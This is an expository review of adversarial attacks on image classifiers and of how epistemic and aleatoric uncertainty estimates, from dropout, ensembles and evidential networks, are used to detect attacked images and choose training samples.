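# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in adversarial robustness: detecting attacks and choosing training samples

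## Adversarial examples and the two kinds of uncertainty

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Uncertainty estimation gives each of a model's answers a score that should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to combine the two, mostly in image classifiers, which are neural networks that take an image and return a probability for each label on a fixed list. They have used uncertainty scores to detect inputs that an attacker has altered and to choose training examples intended to make a classifier more robust. Both uses depend on distinguishing uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by insufficient training data.

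### Perturbation limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. Given an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly, a distance $d$ and a limit $\epsilon$, an adversarial example for $x$ is any valid image $z$ with $d(x,z) \le \epsilon$ that the classifier labels differently. The distance and the limit make up the threat model, and a robustness figure means little without it.

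Most benchmark work uses one of two distances. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, so limiting it lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and limiting it lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot if the rest stay nearly the same. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. The usual $\ell_2$ limit is 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An image has 3,072 such values, so an attacker who spread the $\ell_2$ budget evenly could move each by only about 2.3/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, therefore treats the $\ell_2$ limit as the weaker threat.

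Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for why such small changes matter. It starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only $\epsilon$. Goodfellow et al. argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. Their one-step attack made a network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 test images and assign an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels. The networks were small by later standards and the perturbation limit was different, so the error rate is mainly of historical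 interest. The high confidence matters more for what follows, because it shows that a single network's own probability can be high on exactly the inputs where a warning would be useful.

### How an attack searches

Training a classifier means lowering a loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. An attacker with access to the network can run the same machinery in the other direction. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, which way to move it to make the loss rise. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field, repeats a small step of this kind:

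$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the limit. The search starts from a random point in $\mathcal{S}$. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection then clips any value that exceeds the limit. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 during training and 20 steps for their hardest test.

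PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. When it fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have got stuck. Croce and Hein traced many of the failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If a network gives the right label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack has no gradient to follow. For example, one published CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% against a combination of attacks.

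That combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to avoid tuning an attack by hand for each new defence. It contains two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not change when the network's raw scores are rescaled. A third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and a fourth searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy (accuracy on inputs attacked within the stated limit) was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. Nine classifiers with a random component needed a modified procedure that averages the gradient over 20 passes at each step. All nine also scored below their reported figures,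 seven of them by more than 10 points. These results are relevant here because several popular uncertainty methods work by making the network random.

AutoAttack is a minimum test, because an adaptive attack, designed against a particular defence, can still succeed where AutoAttack fails. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the public leaderboard for robust models, explicitly welcomes adaptive evaluations as a safeguard against defences that fit AutoAttack too closely. For example, MeanSparse, a method near the top of the leaderboard, keeps 75.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but the leaderboard lists 73.10% after an attack that works around its extra component. Bunzel still calls it the most robust model, based on the higher figure. With the corrected figure, it ranks below the model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson,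 Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which has 73.71% accuracy and which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks first.

### Adversarial training

The defence behind those figures is adversarial training: training a model on perturbed inputs that an attack on the model itself has found. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem. For a training set of $N$ labelled images it reads

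$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ its label and $\delta_i$ its own perturbation. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for each image. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, to find parameters for which even that loss is low. In practice each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the network on the perturbed versions as if they were ordinary data. If the inner search really found the maximum, a loss near zero would amount to a guarantee, on those images, against every perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$. PGD only approximates the maximum, and new images may behave differently, which is why the result still needs testing.

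Adversarial training makes networks much more accurate under attack. An ordinary network on RobustBench correctly classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, but 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04% under the same attack. Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to 73.71% with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images.

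Adversarial training also takes much more compute and lowers accuracy on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much compute as a normal one. Bunzel finds that the 96 robust CIFAR-10 models he could match by architecture are on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images than their ordinary counterparts. More than half of those matches are to a related architecture, but the exact matches alone give a similar gap of 7.92 points. It would therefore be useful to know which images and perturbations are worth training on.

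### Ambiguity and ignorance

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) mentions a handwritten digit that could be either a 1 or a 7. Even the best possible classifier would split its probability between the two. This uncertainty about the label is aleatoric, meaning that more training data would not remove it.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data could reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has trained only on Arabic digits and is shown the Roman numeral IV. The image is clear and its label is 4, but the training data did not determine how the network should behave on such inputs. Training on a batch of labelled Roman numerals would probably resolve the uncertainty.

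A single probability cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with a coin. Someone who knows the coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and considers every possible bias equally likely, averages over the biases and also gets 1/2. The second person's ignorance was represented by the spread of the candidate models, which the averaging removed. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty therefore usually compare the outputs of several plausible models.

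Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what the learner can measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object but separate completely when it has a second. Similarly, a scanner records only the ink of the digit, but a tablet that recorded the pen's path might show whether the writer began with the horizontal bar of a 7. The uncertainty would then no longer be aleatoric. Part of it would remain as epistemic uncertainty until enough pen paths had been collected, because a model with more features needs more training data.

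The class of models matters in the same way. Suppose a learner must find which region of a plane contains the positive examples. If it can assume that the region is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, a few examples can be enough to determine the label of a new point. If the rectangle may also be tilted, the same examples can leave that label uncertain. An epistemic uncertainty score is therefore always relative to the models being compared. Using the score normally involves assuming that at least one of these models is good. If none is, they can all make the same wrong prediction.

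Adversarial examples can also involve both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had perturbed, within the 8/255 limit, to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimated that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. High aleatoric uncertainty would be correct for such images.

### What uncertainty was supposed to do

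Smith and Gal explain why epistemic uncertainty might help detect attacks. If attacks push images into regions where the training data put few constraints on the model, attacked images should have high epistemic uncertainty, while the ambiguous digit should have only aleatoric uncertainty. A detector that used only epistemic uncertainty would then catch attacks without flagging ambiguous digits. An earlier finding by Goodfellow and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. They noted that models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. To the extent that plausible models make the same mistake on an attacked image, measuring their disagreement will not detect the attack.

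The other hope is that the same measure can identify the training samples that would improve robustness most. The idea comes from active learning, which selects for labelling the examples that would most reduce a model's uncertainty. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a kind of active learning, and as a search for hard examples among the noisy versions of each image. In their control experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network trained on gradient-based perturbations misclassified 17.9% of adversarial examples, while networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% or more. The choice of training points near each image therefore matters a great deal. The experiment doesn't show whether the choice of images matters as much, and the image most useful for learning labels may not be the one that would most improve robust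 accuracy.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold that an operator picks. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of untouched inputs that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either, so a true positive rate is nearly uninformative without the matching false positive rate.

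The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a score separates attacked images from clean ones without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Suppose three attacked images have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean ones have scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacked image scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three attacks, with a false positive rate of 25%. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, attacked images tend to look *more* certain than clean ones.

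These AUROC values depend on which inputs count as positives. Researchers also use other positives, such as natural errors (misclassifications of inputs that nobody has tampered with), and a score can do well on one task and badly on another. Alarms are also less useful when attacks are rare, which AUROC does not reflect. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5% will flag 90 attacks and 4,995 clean images out of 100,000 inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

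## How the two uncertainties are computed

With several plausible models, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty of their averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions.

### Splitting the entropy

Suppose a classifier gives label $y$ the probability $p_y$. The entropy of that prediction is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y$$

Entropy is zero when one label has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ labels are equally likely. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

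Let $M$ models give predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ for the same image, with average $\bar p$. The predictive entropy $H(\bar p)$ measures total uncertainty. The expected entropy, the average of the entropies of the $M$ individual predictions, measures aleatoric uncertainty. The reasoning is that fixing one model removes all doubt about which model is right, so any spread left in its probabilities must come from the image.

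The two quantities differ by a term that depends only on how far the models are from their average. Since $\bar p_y$ is itself an average over models,

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p_y \log \bar p_y = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_y p^{(m)}_y \log \bar p_y$$

Writing $\log \bar p_y$ as $\log p^{(m)}_y - \log\big(p^{(m)}_y/\bar p_y\big)$ splits the right-hand side in two:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_y p^{(m)}_y \log \frac{p^{(m)}_y}{\bar p_y}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

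The inner sum of the last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of one model's prediction from the average prediction. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two predictions are identical, so mutual information is zero exactly when all the models give the same probabilities. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) write mutual information in this form for finite sets of models in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) uses the same three averages.

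In information theory, mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here the variables are the label and the identity of the right model. Smith and Gal explain the link to epistemic uncertainty by noting that if the training data already determine the model's behaviour at some input, one more label there would add almost no information about the model.

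Three two-class cases show how the terms behave, in nats:

| Predictions of the models | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5/0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half give 0.99/0.01, half give 0.01/0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All give 0.99/0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When every model gives 0.5/0.5, as good models should for a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If half the models confidently predict 1 and the other half confidently predict 7, the average is still 0.5/0.5, so the total uncertainty is the same, but almost all of it now counts as epistemic.

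When all the models give 0.99/0.01, they agree, so mutual information is zero. Any set of models with that average has low mutual information, because expected entropy is never negative and so mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, here 0.056. It reaches this maximum if, for example, 99 models are certain of the first class and one is certain of the second, since expected entropy is then zero. With ten classes and an average of 0.99 still on the first, the maximum is only slightly higher, at 0.078.

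Smith and Gal infer that an attack that raises the probability of a wrong label tends to lower the predictive entropy, which also lowers the maximum possible mutual information. In the two-class case, if an attack raises the *averaged* probability of the wrong label to 0.99, the mutual information must be less than a tenth of its value for the two confident camps. This limit is not guaranteed if the attack only fools a single model to that degree.

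### Dropout runs and ensembles

The formula doesn't specify where the plausible models come from. In Bayesian statistics, they are samples from the posterior, the probability distribution over network parameters given the training data. Weiss and Tonella note that computing the exact posterior quickly becomes intractable for neural networks because it requires too many integrals. Researchers mostly use two substitutes.

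An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, typically on the same data but from different random starting weights. Each network produces one $p^{(m)}$. Because training takes a lot of computation, $M$ is usually between five and ten, according to Wimmer and colleagues.

MC dropout needs only one trained network. Many networks train with dropout, which sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero at each training step to limit overfitting. Normally the engineer disables it after training. MC dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network $T$ times, with different units at zero each time. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani justified this in 2016 by showing that dropout training can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference, so that each pass acts as a sample from an approximate posterior. The rest is bookkeeping:

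1. Average the $T$ probability vectors and take the entropy of the average (predictive entropy).
2. Take the entropy of each vector separately and average the $T$ results (expected entropy).
3. Subtract the second number from the first (mutual information).

Weiss and Tonella rate the extra training effort for MC dropout as minimal and the prediction effort as high. They rate both as high for ensembles, which also need $M$ times the storage. However, dropout passes vary less than ensemble members because they all share one set of trained weights, and Smith and Gal found gaps in dropout uncertainty away from the training data.

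A single deterministic network always gives zero mutual information. Every run produces the same prediction, so the entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) gives the general bound that mutual information is at most $\log \min(C, M)$, which is $\log 1 = 0$ for one model. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from the definition, since a learner that outputs one distribution cannot express doubt about it. The zero therefore comes from the output format and is not evidence of knowledge. A single network trained only on Arabic digits may well give spread-out probabilities for a Roman numeral, and its entropy may be a useful warning, but the formula would count all of that uncertainty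 as aleatoric.

Small ensembles have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose that for some image 90% of plausible models predict one class with certainty and 10% predict another with certainty. The true mutual information is 0.325 nats. Five models drawn at random will all come from the majority 59% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero. Averaged over ensembles of five, the estimate is 0.22 nats. Christensen and colleagues show that this bias is always downward and shrinks as models are added. They reduce it with a jackknife correction, which recomputes the predictive entropy with each model left out in turn and extrapolates from the change. The correction needs no further predictions, but it is approximate and can leave some bias when there are few models.

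### Variance as a shortcut

Several early detection studies didn't use entropy at all. They scored an image by the variance of its class probabilities across dropout passes, averaged over the classes:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(p^{(m)}_c - \bar p_c\big)^2$$

Smith and Gal showed that this rather ad hoc score is related to mutual information, which one can write as

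$$I = \sum_c \left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}_c \log p^{(m)}_c - \bar p_c \log \bar p_c\right]$$

The first term of the Taylor series of the logarithm around 1 is $\log p \approx p - 1$. With this substitution, every $p \log p$ becomes $p^2 - p$. The linear parts cancel, because the average of $p^{(m)}_c$ over the models is $\bar p_c$, and what remains is

$$I \approx \sum_c \left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(p^{(m)}_c\big)^2 - \bar p_c^{\,2}\right] = C\,\hat\sigma^2$$

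In the case with two confident camps, each probability lies 0.49 from its mean of 0.5, so each class has a variance of 0.2401. The sum over both classes is 0.480, about three quarters of the exact 0.637. The approximation is too low because it replaces $\ln p$ with $p - 1$, which is inaccurate for small probabilities. At $p = 0.01$, it gives $-0.99$ instead of $-4.6$.

The factor relating the variance to mutual information varies between images, so the two scores can rank images differently, and a detector depends on that ranking. For example, 99 models might be certain that one image belongs to the first class while one model is certain it belongs to the second. For another image, half the models might give 0.6/0.4 and half 0.4/0.6. The summed variances are almost equal, at 0.0198 and 0.0200, but the mutual information is 0.056 for the first image and 0.020 for the second. Mutual information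 therefore gives more weight to rare but confident disagreement. The variance is still a reasonable proxy for it, and results with one score should roughly carry over to the other.

### Evidence from a single pass

Repeated predictions take a lot of computation, so some researchers train one network to output the spread of plausible predictions directly. Evidential deep learning does this with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability vectors. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) describes the standard construction and builds an adversarial training method on it. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each class $c$. The Dirichlet parameters are $\alpha_c = e_c + 1$, and their sum $S$ is the total concentration. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c / S$. The larger $S$ is, the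 more tightly the distribution is concentrated around this prediction.

In the coin example from the previous section, the person who knows nothing about the coin has a Dirichlet(1,1). After seeing 99 heads and 99 tails, the same person would have a Dirichlet(100,100). Both distributions have a mean of $(0.5, 0.5)$, so both have a predictive entropy of 0.693. They differ only in $S$, which is 2 for the first and 200 for the second.

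Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, point out that every term of the entropy split has a closed form for a Dirichlet, so no sampling is necessary. The expected entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(S+1) - \sum_c \frac{\alpha_c}{S}\,\psi(\alpha_c + 1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For whole numbers, differences of $\psi$ reduce to sums of reciprocals. Dirichlet(1,1) gives $\psi(3) - \psi(2) = 1/2$, which leaves a mutual information of about 0.193. Dirichlet(100,100) gives $1/101 + 1/102 + \dots + 1/200 \approx 0.6907$, which leaves about 0.0025. Evidence has removed nearly all the epistemic uncertainty without changing the prediction.

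A trained network's $S$ may not reflect how much data it has had. Sournac and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work showing that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for learning such second-order distributions, which means that no loss based on observed labels is sure to reward a network for the correct spread. In their own loss, for example, the main term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Dirichlet assigns to the observed label $y$, which equals $-\log(\alpha_y / S)$. This term depends only on the Dirichlet's mean, so it has the same value, 0.693, for Dirichlet(1,1) and Dirichlet(100,100), whichever label is observed.

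A second term penalises evidence for the wrong classes, and it does depend on concentration. For ambiguous images, however, it pushes the network towards an output that indicates ignorance rather than ambiguity. If images of a certain kind carry each of two labels half the time, half the evidence counts as wrong whichever label an image has. The penalty is therefore lower for Dirichlet(1,1) than for Dirichlet(100,100), however many such images the training set contains.

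Sournac and colleagues defend the approach by saying that evidential scores often rank inputs well in practice even if their values are unfaithful. They decide which predictions to reject by the entropy of the mean, a measure of total uncertainty that doesn't require $S$ to be right. Independent evidence that the scores rank inputs well is mixed. Mucsányi and colleagues tested methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that two evidential methods were considerably better than the others at predicting which classifications were wrong. The advantage disappeared when they required the methods to have similar classification accuracy.

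### Disagreement without ignorance, and ignorance without disagreement

Even with perfect samples from the posterior, mutual information may be the wrong measure of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but argue that mutual information measures conflict between models, while epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean ignorance. A learner that knows nothing about a two-class problem should have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, but its mutual information is only 0.193 nats, well below its expected entropy of 0.5. The maximum, 0.693, belongs to a learner that knows much more, because it has ruled out everything except that the label is certainly the first class or certainly the second.

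Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when the range of plausible probabilities shifts but keeps the same width. It is lower for a learner that considers all probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely than for one that does the same for probabilities between 0.45 and 0.85. They report values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but integrating the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043, a much smaller difference.

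Their objection to expected entropy matters more in practice. True aleatoric uncertainty does not depend on the size of the training set. But when Wimmer and colleagues trained models on 1% to 100% of the available data, expected entropy started high and fell as the training set grew in three of four cases, clearly so on CIFAR-10. This is probably because poorly trained models give spread-out probabilities, which the formula counts as ambiguity in the image. Adding epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to get the total is also questionable at the start of learning, when a learner that knows nothing should have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty. If total and epistemic uncertainty share a scale, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even when the labels are noisy.

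The split between the two uncertainties also depended on the method of sampling models, even with the same input and formula. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. With an ensemble of ten networks, both terms rose. With a Laplace approximation, which samples models from a Gaussian distribution around one trained network, the increase was almost entirely in mutual information.

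The importance of the conflict objection depends on how the score is used. When two groups of models confidently disagree about an image, a single label would show which group is right, so a high score is appropriate for choosing which image to label next. Wimmer and colleagues note that the decomposition entered machine learning through active learning, for roughly this purpose. An attack detector can also use a score that measures conflict, provided that attacks cause conflict.

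Both uses fail if the models share errors like those that Goodfellow and colleagues noted. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) account for such errors in their definition of epistemic uncertainty. They define it as how much worse the actual predictor does than someone who knew the right function, averaged over all the functions that could have generated the data. For squared error, this excess equals the variance of the plausible functions plus the squared distance between their mean and the prediction. The spread of a set of models can at best estimate the variance.

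To test this, Wizgall and colleagues took 13 tables of real measurements and generated artificial target values so that they could compute the true uncertainties. Across the 17 methods they compared, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, where 1 means that both put the inputs in the same order. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than it followed the full excess error. An evidential network was one of the two worst methods, which weakens the claim that evidential scores rank well. However, all the tasks were regression, so the models predicted a number instead of a class.

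### Correlated estimates

In image classifiers, estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi and colleagues computed both for 12 methods on ImageNet, including ensembles, MC dropout and evidential networks. The rank correlation between expected entropy and mutual information was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. If two scores rank images almost identically, a detector will flag nearly the same images with either one.

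Some correlation is expected because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a model has had less practice with them and should have more epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less. That figure depends partly on the models, since it compares human annotators' disagreement with the models' own epistemic estimates from a related decomposition. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. A correlation as high as 0.78 is therefore not inevitable on ImageNet. But these measurements come from natural test images, and the two terms could still be less correlated on attacked images.

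Some combinations of expected entropy and mutual information are mathematically impossible. If expected entropy is zero, every model is certain of some class. With two models, mutual information is then either 0 nats, if they agree, or 0.693 nats, if they disagree. An intermediate value requires at least one model to be less certain, which raises the expected entropy. Christensen and colleagues show that, for $M$ models, these impossible combinations occur only where expected entropy is at most $\log(2)/M$, or 0.139 nats for five models. They prove the exact shape of the boundary for two classes and support it with simulations for more than two.

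Most predictions of a modern classifier fall in this low range. Suppose four of five models give the first class a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.99. All the doubt arises because the fifth model differs from the rest, yet expected entropy is 0.0112 and mutual information is only 0.0032. Only 22% of the total therefore counts as epistemic, which is the largest share possible for five models and two classes at this total.

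Larger networks are more confident, so the effect should grow with size. In experiments with networks of 4 million to 41 million parameters, Christensen and colleagues found that the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest. Researchers call this shrinkage epistemic collapse. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), from the same group, lists collapse as one reason total uncertainty becomes hard to distinguish from aleatoric uncertainty. It also mentions minimising the training loss as a possible cause of the entanglement. Using more models raised the epistemic share but did not clearly make the two scores less entangled, which suggests that the forbidden region explains only part of the correlation.

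Wizgall and colleagues partly defend the estimates. In their artificial tasks, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true spread of plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so good estimates of the two should also be correlated. The estimates from ensembles were slightly less correlated than the true values (by 0.07), and those from MC dropout slightly more (by 0.08). When epistemic uncertainty was defined more broadly to include the predictor's bias, the estimates were more correlated than the true values for both methods, by 0.10 for ensembles and 0.24 for MC dropout. They conclude that entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues reported, at least when epistemic uncertainty is defined as spread.

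It is doubtful how far this carries over to image classifiers. A regression model can output its prediction and its noise level as two separate numbers, while in a classifier the same probabilities determine both terms. The raw correlations were also much lower, at 0.36 for ensembles and 0.50 for MC dropout.

Another reply is that correlation is the wrong test, because accurate estimates of the two uncertainties will be correlated whenever the uncertainties themselves are. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) favours a criterion under which each estimate should change with its own kind of uncertainty and stay the same when only the other kind changes. It reports that in an earlier benchmark built on this criterion, ensembles with the entropy split came closest to meeting it, but no method fully did. How the network was trained may matter a great deal. In one of the paper's own comparisons,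 the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the true aleatoric uncertainty for a pretrained model and 0.312 for a model trained from scratch.

Other researchers have changed the measure or the network. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) builds on the criticism by Wimmer and colleagues and quantifies uncertainty separately for each label. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives the two uncertainties separate sets of parameters, one trained to predict the model's reducible errors and the other to predict how ambiguous the labels are. According to its abstract, this substantially lowered the correlation between the two uncertainties on five benchmarks without hurting predictions, and the aleatoric scores tracked ambiguity in the annotations. The design needs training data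 that reveal such ambiguity, which ordinary datasets with one label per image do not. A low correlation also does not show that the estimates are accurate. In tests by Wizgall and colleagues, the methods with the least excess correlation were not generally the closest to the true uncertainties.

An accurate epistemic score may not be the best detector. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. When they used all the wines, the methods ranked in nearly the same order for detection as for the accuracy of their estimates, but simple distance from the training data also detected red wine with an AUROC of 0.98. When they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the two methods that had best recovered the true uncertainty dropped to 0.55 and 0.53, close to chance, and an ensemble came first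 with 0.67.

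## Why an attack might raise epistemic uncertainty

The expectation that attacked images would have high epistemic uncertainty rests on four premises:

1. An attack moves an image away from the kind of images on which the model trained.
2. A model that fully represented its own ignorance would be unsure about such an image.
3. Mutual information would register this ignorance.
4. Natural images that are merely ambiguous would leave mutual information low.

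Smith and Gal tested parts of this argument on MNIST in 2018, with mostly encouraging results. The argument's weakest step is the inference that if an image is unusual, plausible models will make different predictions about it.

### Leaving the data manifold

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, but almost every point in that space looks like static. According to the data manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Moving along it changes features such as the slant of a digit or the pose of a dog. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the images of one CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 dimensions. The method used, which compares distances between neighbouring images, tends to underestimate this number,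 but even several times 20 would be far below 3,072.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, explain why an attack should move an image off the data manifold. Moving along the manifold from one class to another changes what the image shows. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's label but not the label a person would give, so it must have moved the image off the manifold. This inference isn't conclusive, because a network could also misclassify a slightly more slanted 4, which is still a 4 and still on the manifold.

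An attacked image may be close to images of the wrong class even if it is off the manifold. Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through an iterative attack and used features from the network's last hidden layer to estimate how densely the training images of each class surrounded them. The density of the correct class fell and that of the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the predicted label changed. They interpret this as movement towards the wrong class's part of the manifold, but not onto it. However, it also means that, in these features, the image became more like a familiar example of the wrong class.

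Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, tested the premise more directly. Nobody knows the true density of real images, so they built a dataset for which they could calculate it. They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each image to a short code and decodes the code back into an image. Theirs compressed each MNIST digit to two numbers, which gave its position in a two-dimensional latent space. They placed a small Gaussian on the code of each 0, 1 and 4, and decoded 5,000 samples from the resulting density. When they attacked an ordinary network trained on these images, the density at the attacked image fell on average with each step, and it was already low while the images still resembled the originals.

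This is good evidence for the premise on that dataset, but the dataset makes the result hard to avoid. A two-dimensional surface fills almost none of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, so almost any change to an image on the surface, including harmless random noise, moves it off.

Attacks can also succeed without leaving the manifold. Gal and Smith discuss a 2018 experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million random points to tell apart two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. An attack restricted to the surface of a sphere still found points that the network misclassified.

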